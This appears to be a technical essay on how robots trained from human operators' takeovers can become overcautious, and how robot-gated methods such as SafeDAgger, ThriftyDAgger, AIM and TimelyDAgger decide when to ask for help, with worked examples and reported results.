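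Whether the robot becomes overcautious also depends on the operator's other reasons for taking over. Suppose the stricter operator is also impatient, and takes over on 20% of detours because the robot is taking too long. The detour is then worth −0.2 and the aisle −0.1, so the robot should use the aisle. The penalty leads to overcaution mainly when operators take over because of apparent danger but not because of slowness.

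### Why the mistake persists

Suppose the more relaxed operator replaces the stricter one. The aisle is now the better route, but the robot no longer goes there, so it gets no evidence that takeovers there have become less frequent. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because a robot that underestimates the takeover rate keeps using the aisle and incurring penalties until its estimate rises.

Bad luck can have the same effect even with the relaxed operator. Suppose a new robot starts in the aisle and switches to the detour for good once its average result in the aisle is worse than the detour's, which happens when takeovers outnumber undisturbed passes. If the operator takes over on 10% of passes, the chance that the robot ever switches is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%. In most of these cases, the operator takes over on the first pass.

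The developer can prevent this by occasionally sending the robot through the aisle regardless of its estimate. If the log contains 20 passes under the stricter operator, who took over in 12, about six passes under the more relaxed operator should bring the overall takeover rate below 50%. At one trial pass in every 20 trips, that takes about 120 trips. Trial passes don't help while the stricter operator is on duty, because they only confirm the 60% takeover rate. In that case the developer could replay the old takeovers and remove the penalty from those that prevented nothing.

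Neural networks may not stay in this trap as reliably as the example implies, because they forget. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and penalised outcomes they had declared catastrophic. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the program was penalised for moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. It learned to avoid this most of the time but still tried it occasionally. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the penalised move varied between one in a billion and three in ten. When Saunders and colleagues switched off learning, the attempts fell from about 12 per 1,000 games to 3, which suggests that continued training was overwriting what the network had learned about the penalty.

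A robot that forgot in this way would sometimes go back into the aisle and might discover that it was safe, but it would also go back to places that really are dangerous. RLIF trains on all its earlier data, so it probably forgets less and stays overcautious for longer.

### A car rewarded for distance

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment that rewarded a real car for making progress. The company Wayve trained a small electric car to follow its lane along 250 metres of road, using a single camera. The reward was the car's forward speed, and each attempt ended when the safety driver took over, so a takeover meant no reward for the distance the car could still have covered.

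A parked car earns nothing under this reward, which rules out the simplest kind of overcaution. How much slowing down it allows depends on the discount factor γ. If the car drives at a constant speed v and the chance of a takeover at each step is p, the total reward it can expect is

$$\frac{v}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

Kendall and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9. At that value, halving the speed to avoid all takeovers gives a higher expected return only if the chance of a takeover at full speed is above 11% per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls to 1%. A developer can therefore make a car much more cautious by raising the discount factor, without changing the reward or the operator's instructions.

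Kendall and colleagues point out that the car might also be overcautious by avoiding difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in the UK, where that means crossing oncoming traffic. The speed reward wouldn't discourage this, because the car would cover just as much distance by other routes. They suggest that later work could make the reward depend on following navigation commands, but the lane-following test could not show how serious the problem is.

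Their safety driver also had an "undo" command, which discarded an attempt and restored the policy to its earlier state. The driver used it when an attempt ended for a reason other than bad driving, most often because somebody else wanted to use the road. The command quickly keeps irrelevant takeovers out of the training data, but it doesn't catch false alarms, because an operator who wrongly believes the car was about to crash has no reason to use it. There were probably few false alarms in this experiment anyway, since the driver took over after the car had left its lane and could not recover.

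### Many ways to avoid a takeover

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (February 2026), Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa explain why a policy can avoid every takeover and still be useless. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If each of these frequencies is a coordinate, every policy corresponds to a point, and all the possible points together form a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. The expected amount of takeover is

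$$I(d) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

where d(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in state s, and φ(s, a) is the probability that the operator takes over when it does.

If this solid rests on a table so that each point's height shows how many takeovers its policy causes, the policies with the fewest takeovers are the points touching the table. Because I is a weighted sum of the coordinates, these points form a single corner, an edge or a whole flat face.

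If the operator takes over whenever the robot does anything other than the best action, only the best policy avoids all takeovers. If the operator objects to just one action in one state, many policies avoid takeovers, including useless ones. For example, if an operator stops a warehouse robot only when it speeds near people, the robot can avoid takeovers equally well by delivering parcels without speeding near people or by staying at its charger. Pronovost and colleagues call takeovers informative if all the policies that best avoid them do the real task about equally well.

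Their simulated supervisor knew the best policy π* for each task, and took over when

$$Q^*(s, \pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,a) > B$$

Q* is the total task reward that the robot can still earn after an action, so the supervisor took over when the robot's action would lose more than B of this reward. In Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land softly, the experiments used B values of 1, 3 and 5 and counted a total reward of 200 as success. As B rises, the supervisor allows larger mistakes, and more policies avoid takeovers without doing the task well.

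A low B makes this supervisor strict about every kind of mistake, including wasting time. Human operators may well be strict about danger and relaxed about everything else. To simulate such operators, Pronovost and colleagues built a supervisor that stopped the spacecraft only when it was descending too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to avoid takeovers by staying away from the ground, so the craft did not land. In another simulation, a two-legged runner trained with RLIF bounced up and down and moved forward slowly.

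### Staying close to an earlier policy

Pronovost and colleagues' remedy is a method called Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT). It starts from a prior policy π₀ that already knows something about the task, usually because it has learned from demonstrations. RIFT then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big(-\phi(s_t,a_t) - \omega\, D_{KL}[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)]\big)\right]$$

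The first term is the takeover penalty. The second penalises the new policy for departing from the prior one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant ω sets the weight of this second penalty. If the prior policy usually tries to land, then among policies that avoid takeovers, RIFT will favour those that land over those that hover.

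Pronovost and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective causes no more takeovers than the prior policy, and fewer unless the prior policy had already reached the minimum. The proof does not directly cover how well the policy does the task. They also prove that if at least two takeover-free policies behave differently, any rule for choosing among such policies will choose the wrong one for some task.

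RIFT's results therefore depend on the prior policy. One test used a prior that had learned from takeovers alone. This prior succeeded in nearly half of its landings, and RIFT barely changed that rate, because the prior contained no information about the task beyond what the takeovers had provided.

The aisle example shows how far RIFT would help with false alarms. In the Lunar Lander experiments, the penalty for departing from the prior policy was about 0.2 times the squared difference between the two policies' actions, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose the robot's prior policy uses the aisle, and turning off towards the detour takes ten steps of steering that differs from the prior by 0.5. The penalty is 0.05 per step, or 0.5 for the whole turn, the same as the time that the aisle saves. A robot trained with RIFT would then keep using the aisle if its operator steps in on 10% of passes,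 but would take the detour if its operator steps in on 60%.

In this example, RIFT uses the prior policy to make up for the missing reward for speed, which RLIF can't do. But RIFT still treats the takeovers as reliable, so the stricter operator's false alarms keep the robot out of a safe aisle.

### Late, false and missed takeovers

Pronovost and colleagues also tested both methods with unreliable supervisors in Lunar Lander. The table gives the share of successful landings.

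| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable (two sets of runs) | 62% and 66% | 99% |
| Takes over 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Takes over 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Takes over 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
| 40% chance of a false alarm per run | 58% | 97% |
| 90% chance of a false alarm per run | 67% | 91% |
| 98% chance of a false alarm per run | 43% | 78% |
| 99% chance of a false alarm per run | 59% | 61% |
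| Misses 80% of the steps that warrant a takeover | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that warrant a takeover | 20% | 95% |

RIFT did well under almost all of these conditions. RLIF's figures are uncertain by 14 to 25 percentage points in most rows, so the differences between its results at different false-alarm rates probably mean little, but it clearly failed when takeovers came 32 or more steps late. At the highest false-alarm rate, the two methods did about equally well, although the paper describes RIFT's advantage under false alarms as statistically significant.

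The false alarms in this test came at random moments, which makes them less harmful than those in the aisle. If a landing takes 200 steps, a 90% chance of a false alarm per run is about 1.1% per step wherever the craft is, so the policy can't reduce the risk by avoiding any particular place. If an operator is always nervous about the same aisle, the policy can reduce false alarms by avoiding that aisle, so RIFT's good results with random false alarms may not hold for such an operator.

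The missed takeovers were also random, with an independent chance of a takeover at each bad step. A supervisor who misses 90% of bad steps therefore still catches about 88% of errors that last 20 steps. Such a supervisor is more like an operator who reacts late than one who has stopped watching.

Another experiment comes closer to precautionary takeovers. The supervisor again took over based on descent speed, but Pronovost and colleagues extended the forbidden range to cover some or all of the speeds at which the expert policy itself descended. RLIF again stayed away from the ground. RIFT landed, but it adopted the supervisor's excessive caution about speed, approaching more slowly than either the expert or the prior policy and sometimes circling back for a second attempt. This isn't necessarily bad if only landing matters, though a delivery company would care about the lost time.

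How the program records the end of an attempt can also cause overcaution. In these experiments, as in Wayve's, a takeover stopped the run. If the learning algorithm treats this as the end of all future reward, a takeover reduces the total reward by far more than the penalty. For example, if every ordinary step brings a reward of 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the discounted future reward adds up to 10, or ten times a takeover penalty of 1.

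Pronovost and colleagues tested this by setting the takeover penalty to zero, but the policy still learned to avoid takeovers, and its success rate fell sharply. They solved the problem by including the estimated value of the next state when a run was cut short, as if the run had continued. Wayve's car, by contrast, learned from the loss of future reward, which was its only penalty for a takeover.

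Pronovost and colleagues used no human supervisors in any of these experiments because they wanted precise control over when takeovers happened. They also implemented RLIF as RIFT with ω set to zero, so it may not perform exactly like the original program. When Luo and colleagues had a person supervise RLIF on a real robot arm, the arm learned to insert a peg and unfold a cloth. A person watching a five-second task probably steps in when the robot stalls as well as when it makes a mistake, and such takeovers would be informative in Pronovost and colleagues' sense.

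### Classifiers that inherit false alarms

A developer can train a separate network to predict takeovers and use it to restrict what the policy does, instead of penalising takeovers. Saunders and colleagues mainly used this method in their Atari experiments, with two of them acting as overseers. For the first 4.5 hours of a program's training on a game, which ran in slow motion, the overseer blocked any action about to cause a forbidden outcome and replaced it with a safe one. They trained a classifier called the Blocker on these decisions, and it then supervised the program permanently.

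The Blocker scores each action and blocks those that score above a threshold. Saunders and colleagues considered missed dangers much worse than false alarms, so they recommended starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the program can learn the game.

In the aisle example, a well-calibrated classifier would give the aisle a score of 0.6 if it learned from the stricter operator and 0.1 if it learned from the relaxed one. With a threshold of 0.5, the policy would close the aisle only if the classifier learned from the stricter operator. With a threshold of 0.05, it would close the aisle in both cases, even though the relaxed operator let the robot through nine times out of ten. Setting the threshold low to avoid missing dangers can therefore make the policy more cautious than the person it learned from.

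The Atari programs did not seem to become overcautious. They learned faster and scored higher with the Blocker than with a penalty alone. In Pong and the shooting game Space Invaders, the Blocker prevented every forbidden outcome. In the chase game Road Runner, where the forbidden outcome was dying on the first level, it reduced deaths from 5 per 1,000 frames to 1 per 10,000. But the overseers had defined the forbidden outcomes themselves and could easily recognise them, so they probably raised fewer false alarms than a test driver in traffic would.

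One advantage of a separate classifier is that developers can find and correct its mistakes. An early version of the Road Runner Blocker allowed 2 deaths per 1,000 frames. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among its 20,000 training frames, and retraining brought deaths down to the final figure. They were trying to prevent deaths, but the same kind of review could remove false alarms. This is worth doing before anyone reuses a Blocker with programs it did not learn from, as was done with the Pong Blocker, because its false alarms would affect every new policy.

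*Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a similar method by Hilleli and El-Yaniv. When their classifier detects an unsafe state, it hands control to a policy trained on human demonstrations, and the main policy learns from what that policy does. A false alarm would therefore interrupt acceptable behaviour and add unnecessary corrections to the training data.

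*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used a classifier to choose actions for a small wheeled robot that drove along sidewalks. A person walked nearby with a remote control and disengaged the automation when the robot hit something or drove into the street or a driveway. There were 1,926 disengagements over 17.4 km, or about one every 9 metres. The classifier, a neural network, learned to predict from a camera image and a planned sequence of steering commands when a disengagement would occur. The robot compared thousands of sequences, carried out the first command from the sequence with the lowest predicted risk, and then planned again.

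On 2.3 km of sidewalks that were not in the training data, LaND drove the robot an average of 87.5 metres between disengagements, compared with 13.4 metres for a policy that copied recorded driving and 2 metres for a version of Wayve's method. The last figure is weak evidence about Wayve's original system, because Kahn and colleagues did not have its code. They built their version from existing programs and replaced the reward for speed with a penalty of 1 for each disengagement. After they trained LaND on another 1.3 km, its average distance between disengagements on that stretch rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres, which implies that disengagements fell from about 13 to 6.

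LaND is good evidence that real disengagements can teach a robot where not to drive, but it provides little evidence about overcaution. The robot controlled only its steering, so it could not make itself safer by slowing down or stopping. The planner could also include a term that rewards heading towards a goal, but Kahn and colleagues set it to zero because the test routes had no junctions. If the robot had also controlled its speed, standing still might have had the lowest predicted risk.

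Anyone who adds a goal should also check whether the predicted risks are too high. Kahn and colleagues made half of the examples in each training batch end in a disengagement, so that the network had enough of them to learn from. If only 20% of the recorded sequences ended that way, the network would predict a 50% risk for a stretch where the real risk was 20%. This inflation matters little when the robot only compares routes by risk, but once a goal is added, it would give safety too much weight against progress.

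### Copying unnecessary braking

A policy that copies corrections can become overcautious even if its training uses no penalty or classifier. Suppose a car safely passes parked vans 100 times. On ten of these passes the operator takes over and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and on the other 90 the policy drives on without braking. How hard the next policy brakes for a van depends on which of these passes it learns from. The figures below are for training that minimises squared error on one example per pass, with no other data.

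| Training data | Braking that the policy learns |
|---|---|
| The operator's ten corrections only, as in HG-DAgger | 4.0 m/s² |
| Half of each batch from the corrections, as in IWR | 2.0 m/s² |
| All 100 passes with equal weight | 0.4 m/s² |

A policy that copies only the corrections will brake hard at every van, even though the operator braked hard at only one in ten. In practice, the original demonstrations would probably include some vans and reduce the effect. Reinforcement learning methods can have a similar problem if they treat corrections as demonstrations. According to *UniIntervene++*, the HIL-SERL system stores each correction twice, once with its demonstrations and once with the robot's own experience.

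The best evidence from human operators comes from Jiang and colleagues' robot-arm study, in which policies trained on ordinary corrections made more recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. But those corrections were often late, so the study doesn't show how precautionary takeovers affect a policy.

This overcaution may be easier to reverse than the robot's avoidance of the aisle, because the car still drives past the vans. If the operator gets tired of the braking and takes over to keep the car moving, the policy gets an example of the right behaviour. An operator whose instructions mention only safety might never take over for that reason.

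### When early takeovers are the right choice

Staying out of the aisle is overcautious only if the aisle is safe. Suppose that on 1% of passes a worker steps out and the robot would hit them, and that a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a takeover. The value of using the aisle without an operator is then 0.5 − 10 = −9.5. The stricter operator's takeovers lead the robot to take the detour, which is now correct. The relaxed operator's takeovers would lead it to use the aisle if those takeovers were unrelated to when workers stepped out.

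A developer who doesn't know whether the aisle is safe should compare the two possible mistakes. An unnecessary detour loses 0.5 per trip, while wrongly using the aisle loses 9.5, so the detour is better if there is more than a 5% chance that the aisle is dangerous. If the worst possible outcome is a dented box, counted as a loss of 10, the aisle still has a value of 0.4 when the robot dents a box on 1% of passes, and avoiding it would waste time.

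Early takeovers also protect people while the policy is still learning. A policy that learns only from penalties has to cause harm, or come close, before it can learn to avoid it. Without oversight, Saunders and colleagues' programs caused more than 10,000 forbidden outcomes in each game. Those failures are harmless in Pong but would be unacceptable on a road. Even *UniIntervene++*, which has a learned intervention agent, keeps human takeover as a backstop.

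Some dangers also cannot be averted at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues chose forbidden outcomes that the overseer could prevent just before they happened. They note that other failures, such as losing a point in Pong, may result from a mistake made hundreds of frames earlier. Similarly, a lorry driver on a wet downhill road has to brake long before the junction.

Stopping early can also improve the policy. Kendall and colleagues found in simulation that ending attempts conservatively led to better driving. Their simulator applied a consistent rule, ending each attempt when the car left its lane, so the finding may not apply to nervous operators.

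Safe data collection leaves few examples of real danger. Early in the Pong experiment, about one in 166 observations showed a forbidden move, and the overseers collected the 120 examples they needed in about four hours. Once the program had learned to avoid such moves, the rate fell to about one in 100,000. Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days of continuous watching.

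## Letting the robot decide when to ask for help

Few operators could watch for rare dangers day after day, and a large fleet may have more robots than operators. Human-gated methods such as HG-DAgger require the operator to keep watching. In robot-gated methods, the robot monitors itself and asks for help when some signal passes a threshold, so the operator can do other work between requests.

A robot that uses a threshold to decide when to ask for help applies the same rule throughout a shift, while a human operator may tire. But developers still have to choose the signal and set the threshold. If they set it using people's takeovers, it can reproduce the operators' delay and caution.

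Robot gating also changes what the absence of a takeover means, because if the robot hasn't asked for help, perhaps nobody was watching. Methods that learn from uninterrupted driving, such as EIL and RLIF, would then treat the robot's own confidence as a person's judgement.

### Predicting disagreement with the expert

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, proposed an early robot-gated method called SafeDAgger. A second network predicts from the camera image whether the policy's steering differs too much from the expert's, which means that

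$$\|\pi(s) - \pi^*(s)\|^2 > \tau$$

where π(s) is the policy's steering and π*(s) is the expert's. If the network predicts a difference above τ, the expert drives, and only those steps join the training data.

Zhang and Cho set τ to 0.0025, which corresponds to a steering difference of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. They chose this value so that about a fifth of the initial training examples would count as unsafe, and did not derive it from the risk of a crash. The measure also ignored the brake, so a policy that steered correctly but failed to brake for a stopped car would have counted as safe.

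SafeDAgger was tested in a racing simulator, where the expert was a program that knew the exact positions of the other cars. With the second network in place, even the first policy drove perfectly, with the program in control 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds, the policy drove perfectly by itself.

Disagreement is only a rough guide to danger. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) argue in *EnsembleDAgger* that a single disagreement threshold is too cautious when the robot is far from danger and too lax when it is close. A steering difference of 0.05 hardly matters in the middle of an empty road but may matter a great deal beside a wall.

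### Disagreement among several networks

Menda and colleagues therefore add a measure of the policy's doubt. They train several networks on the same task and compare their outputs, which tend to be similar in familiar states and to diverge in unfamiliar ones. The policy may act only if

$$\|\bar a - a^*\|^2 \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \sigma^2 \le \chi$$

where ā is the networks' average action, a* is the expert's action, σ² is the variance among the networks, and χ is the most doubt the developer allows. Suppose five networks propose steering angles of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees. The average is 2 and the variance is 0.4. If they propose −8, 0, 2, 6 and 10 degrees, the average is still 2 but the variance is about 37, and the robot should probably ask for help.

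The method assumes that experts avoid danger, so states missing from their demonstrations are more likely to be dangerous. That is plausible near a wall, but a warehouse aisle with a freshly painted floor is also unfamiliar, and the robot would ask for help there needlessly. Failing to ask for help when it is needed is a more serious mistake. This can happen because all the networks learn from the same data, so they can agree on the same wrong action. If the operator always brakes for parked vans that the car could safely pass, every network will learn to brake, and the car won't ask for help because the doubt will be low.

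The disagreement condition also requires the expert's action at every step. *CubeDAgger* (2025) points out that this reduces the delay caused by a human deciding when to take over. But the operator then has to keep steering while the policy drives, which DAgger's drone pilots found hard. With the doubt condition alone, the expert doesn't have to act until the robot asks for help. Menda and colleagues report that, in simulations of a pendulum and a running robot, this trained better policies than the disagreement condition alone.

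### When the help should end

If a single threshold both starts and ends help, control can pass back and forth every step or two when the predicted disagreement hovers around it. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two thresholds. The robot asks for help when the predicted disagreement rises above the higher one, and takes back control only when the actual disagreement has fallen below the lower one. The system can measure the actual disagreement while the operator is supplying actions.

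Hoque and colleagues write the operator's burden as

$$B = L \cdot C + D$$

where C is the number of switches between human and robot control, L is the time each switch takes, and D is the number of actions the operator carries out. Time is in units of one action. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost 20L + 20, because each takeover involves two switches, while two takeovers of ten actions cost 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the totals are 120 and 40.

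In a test of SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, a robot arm had to smooth, align and fold a cloth while a person answered its requests for help. The policy did not learn during the test. It completed none of ten trials without help, two of ten with SafeDAgger's single threshold, and eight of ten with LazyDAgger's pair of thresholds. LazyDAgger also reduced the number of switches between robot and human control from 53 to 21, although the person carried out more actions (43 against 34).

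Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot did not ask for help, even though its actions were very different from what the person would have done. The same fault caused three of SafeDAgger's eight failures. Making takeovers longer doesn't solve this problem, because the robot never asks the person to take over.

Setting the thresholds also takes human effort. Hoque and colleagues started from SafeDAgger's rule of counting a fifth of the examples as unsafe, then adjusted the thresholds by hand. After each change they had to rerun the experiment, which made more work for the supervisor.

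### Novelty, risk and a budget for help

A robot can be in a familiar state and still be likely to fail, for instance when it has to place a ring over a peg. In ThriftyDAgger, the robot therefore asks for help if a state is either novel or risky. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, measure novelty by the disagreement among several networks. For risk, they train another network to estimate the probability Q that the policy will complete the task, with later success counting for less, and use

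$$\text{Risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q(s,a)$$

The developer sets these thresholds indirectly, by limiting how often the robot may ask for help. With a limit of 1%, each threshold is the level that its signal exceeded in 1% of the states the robot has visited.

In a simulated ring-and-peg task with a human operator, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded in 73 of 100 unaided trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. Removing either the novelty signal or the risk signal lowered ThriftyDAgger's successes to 49. However, the operator supplied 44 actions per successful training run with ThriftyDAgger and only 20 with HG-DAgger, so better timing may account for only part of the gain. When a real surgical robot routed a cable around pegs, the two methods used similar amounts of human help and their results were closer, with ThriftyDAgger succeeding in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger in 10.

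In a test of how robot gating affects operators, ten people each supervised three simulated robots for 350 time steps. With the robot-gated methods, they played a memory card game until a robot asked for help. With HG-DAgger, they watched the robots continuously instead.

| Method | Tasks the robots completed | Takeovers | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
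| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 |
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | did not play |

The robots completed more tasks with ThriftyDAgger than when people gave them their full attention. But watching three robots at once is difficult, so the result may not hold for one operator watching one robot.

A budget limits how often the robot asks for help, regardless of how many situations are dangerous. Suppose a robot meets 10,000 separate situations and asks for help in the 100 that score highest on one signal. If 300 are dangerous, the robot doesn't ask for help in at least 200 of them. If only 20 are dangerous, at least 80 of the requests are unnecessary. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be lower at night, when fewer operators may be available. This is practical, but the robot would then ask for help at noon in some situations that it would handle alone at midnight.

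### HG-DAgger's doubt threshold

Instead of choosing a budget, a developer can calibrate the threshold on what operators do. Kelly and colleagues recorded the doubt among several networks at each takeover, and set the threshold to the mean over the last quarter of takeovers:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{N/4}\sum_{i > 3N/4} d_i$$

Here N is the number of takeovers and dᵢ is the doubt at takeover i. With 40 takeovers, τ is the average doubt over the last ten. Kelly and colleagues used the last quarter because by then the policy resembled the finished one. They used τ to judge where the finished policy was safe, and left using it as an automatic gate to later work.

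In simulation, the car started from similar positions, angles and speeds, sometimes with doubt below τ and sometimes with doubt above it. Collisions per metre were 12 times rarer and road departures 20 times rarer when doubt started below τ. The level of doubt at which people take over therefore contains information about danger.

But the threshold has to be quite precise. Kelly and colleagues used it to map safe and dangerous areas around their test vehicle. Raising it by a fairly small factor made the map show dangerous areas as safe, and lowering it made the map too conservative. The learned value was close to the best one across 40 random arrangements of obstacles, but a threshold learned from a less attentive driver could easily be far enough off to cause either error.

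Ana, Ben and Carla's drifting car shows how this could happen. Suppose that doubt rises steadily as the car approaches the edge of the road. A threshold learned from Ana makes the car ask for help one metre from the edge, and one learned from Carla, who was late, makes it ask at 55 centimetres. Carla's threshold already includes her delay, and the next operator's response time adds to it. If the car is moving at 0.3 metres per second, an operator who takes 0.84 seconds to respond to the later request, about the average after an alarm in California's early reports, gets control 30 centimetres from the edge. If the response takes 2.72 seconds, the mean in the wider experiments, the car has already left the road.

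If the log contains equal numbers of takeovers by Ana and Ben, the car asks for help at about 78 centimetres on every shift. This removes the variation between operators, although neither chose that distance. Precautionary takeovers would probably lower the threshold, since they often happen when the policy is working well and its uncertainty is low. The car would then ask too often. Dangers that the operator missed have no effect on the threshold, because they leave no takeover in the log.

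### A learned model of when people take over

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, try to predict takeovers more directly. They give an example in which the networks' disagreement did not rise when the car ahead suddenly turned, but did rise on a curve that the policy could handle. Their method, AIM, learns a value for each action in each state, and a high value means that the operator would probably take over. In the states where the operator drove, training assigns these targets:

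- The operator's own action gets −1.
- The policy's action gets +1 if it differs from the operator's by more than a set amount.

Training also passes these values back to earlier steps, so the robot can ask for help before it makes a mistake. The robot asks when the value of its action is above the 95th percentile of the values for its earlier states. As the policy comes to agree with the operator, fewer of its actions get +1. The operator has to choose when to take over only in the first one or two runs, and after that answers the robot's requests.

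In a driving simulator, the AIM policy succeeded in 82% of test runs, close to the expert's 84%. ThriftyDAgger reached 58%, EnsembleDAgger 60% and HG-DAgger 61%. In a simpler game of navigating several rooms, AIM reached 63% and ThriftyDAgger 42%. AIM used about 400 steps of expert control in that game, compared with 2,000 for ThriftyDAgger.

Each method was limited to 2,000 steps of the expert's time, which for HG-DAgger included time spent watching. In the driving test, HG-DAgger therefore received only about 900 steps of corrections, while AIM received 1,900. This is a fair comparison of the operator's effort, but it doesn't show that AIM chose better moments than HG-DAgger's expert did. The comparison with ThriftyDAgger is more informative, because it and AIM received about the same amount of expert driving.

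In all these tests, a neural network stood in for the human operator, and Cai and colleagues list the lack of human experiments as a limitation. The network took over whenever its action differed from the policy's by more than a fixed amount. AIM uses the same kind of rule to label its training data, so the tests show that AIM works with an operator who is consistent, prompt and correct.

With real people, AIM could inherit all three faults. If the operator needlessly brakes for parked vans, the policy's action, driving on, gets a value of +1, and the robot asks for help at every van. The requests stop once the policy has learned to brake too, because its actions then match the operator's. A developer who sees fewer requests might conclude that the policy has improved. If the operator takes over late, the first part of the error never enters the human data, though passing values back to earlier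 steps may partly compensate. If operators disagree about how to drive, the value of an action depends on whose corrections the system has recorded.

### Adjusting the threshold after each takeover

TimelyDAgger (Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) uses what the expert does after a takeover to judge whether the robot asked for help at the right time. It works with vision-language-action models, in which one part of the network interprets the images and the instruction, and another generates the motion. Its alarm monitors the features that the first part passes to the second. A new camera image can look unusual long before the robot needs help, while an odd movement may appear only after the robot has made a mistake.

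The system first collects these features from the original demonstrations and finds the main directions in which they vary. During a new run, it measures how far the current features z lie from anything that those directions can reproduce:

$$s = \|(I - P)(z - \mu)\|$$

Here μ is the average of the demonstration features, P projects onto the main directions, and I is the identity matrix. The robot asks for help when s is above a threshold γ. To set the initial γ, the developer takes the highest s from each of a set of successful runs and picks a value near the top of those maximums.

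After a request, the expert finishes the task. The system looks at the expert's first few actions and adjusts the threshold for the next run:

- If the expert begins by reversing the robot's last motion, the request probably came too late, and the threshold falls.
- If the expert doesn't reverse the motion and the policy would have acted in much the same way, the request probably came too early, and the threshold rises.
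- In all other cases the threshold stays the same.

The update is

$$\gamma_{i+1} = \gamma_i\, e^{-\beta y_i}$$

where y is 1 for a late request, −1 for an early one and 0 otherwise, and β sets the size of the adjustment. With β = 0.1, a late request lowers a threshold of 10 to about 9.05, and an early one then raises it back to 10.

Setting the threshold this way avoids some of the problems with HG-DAgger's threshold, because it doesn't depend on when people took over in the past. It could also compensate for operators who respond slowly, since a robot that keeps moving while it waits leaves them more to undo, which makes the next request come sooner. But an operator who prefers to grasp an object from the other side may also start by backing the arm away, which would lower the threshold unnecessarily. And if the robot fails without asking for help, the threshold doesn't change.

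The rule also treats early and late requests as equally bad. The threshold stops drifting only when late requests are as common as early ones, which is far too often if a late request can injure somebody. A developer who would accept 99 early requests for each late one could make the downward adjustment 99 times as large as the upward one. Zhao and colleagues used equal adjustments, which suits their aim of getting the most learning from a given amount of expert data.

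#### The timing study and the main results

In Zhao and colleagues' drawer test, the expert took over at one of six fixed steps. Success rose from 42% with immediate takeover to 78% with takeover at step 80. This shows the value of good timing, but because the steps were fixed, the test doesn't show whether the alarm can find the right time.

The main comparison covered 15 combinations of task and model and gave each method the same amount of expert data. TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate in 13 of them. It averaged 70% across all 15, compared with 52% for another robot-gated method, 49% for complete demonstrations and 47% for human gating. In a smaller test on two tasks, adjusting the threshold worked better than leaving it fixed.

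These simulations used a program instead of a human expert and modeled human gating with a rule that took over when it detected a failure. An attentive operator often sees a failure coming, so the 47% probably understates what human gating can do.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on a real robot that had to pick up a cable, pass it from one gripper to the other and plug it into a board. The robot had learned the task with the board in one place, and they moved the board to two new positions. With the same limited amount of expert data, TimelyDAgger had the highest success rate at both positions, followed by human gating and then complete demonstrations. When the expert took over late in the human-gated runs, they had to realign the connector and try again. Much of the data from complete demonstrations covered picking up and passing the cable. However, the results come from selected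 sequences of 30 consecutive trials for each method, and the selection could have affected the comparison.

### Slow responses and dangers the robot misses

LazyDAgger assumes that the robot can pause while it waits for the operator. That is reasonable for a robot folding cloth, but a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers about 41 metres in 2.72 seconds. In one extra experiment, Zhang and Cho trained SafeDAgger's second network to predict disagreement one second ahead, with similar results. One second would be enough for a typical test driver with hands near the wheel, but probably not for somebody who first has to put down a phone. Predicting further ahead would give the operator more time but would probably also cause more false alarms.

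Frequent requests can frustrate and tire operators. In the study with three robots, SafeDAgger interrupted people about 22 times in 350 steps, and users reported more frustration and mental effort than with LazyDAgger or ThriftyDAgger. HG-DAgger was also more tiring than those two, even though its users had no card game to play. Operators who get many needless requests may start to answer more slowly, or hand control back without looking carefully.

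The most dangerous cases are those in which the robot doesn't ask for help. One solution is to let either the robot or the operator start a takeover, as in Confidence-Based Autonomy, an earlier method that Kelly and colleagues compare with their own. Suppose the robot's alarm misses 20% of dangers and a watching operator misses 16%. If their misses are independent, only about 3% of dangers get past both. In practice, both may miss the same subtle errors, which would make the figure higher. If the operator relies on the alarm and stops watching, the figure rises to 20%, which is worse than the 16% the operator would miss without an alarm.
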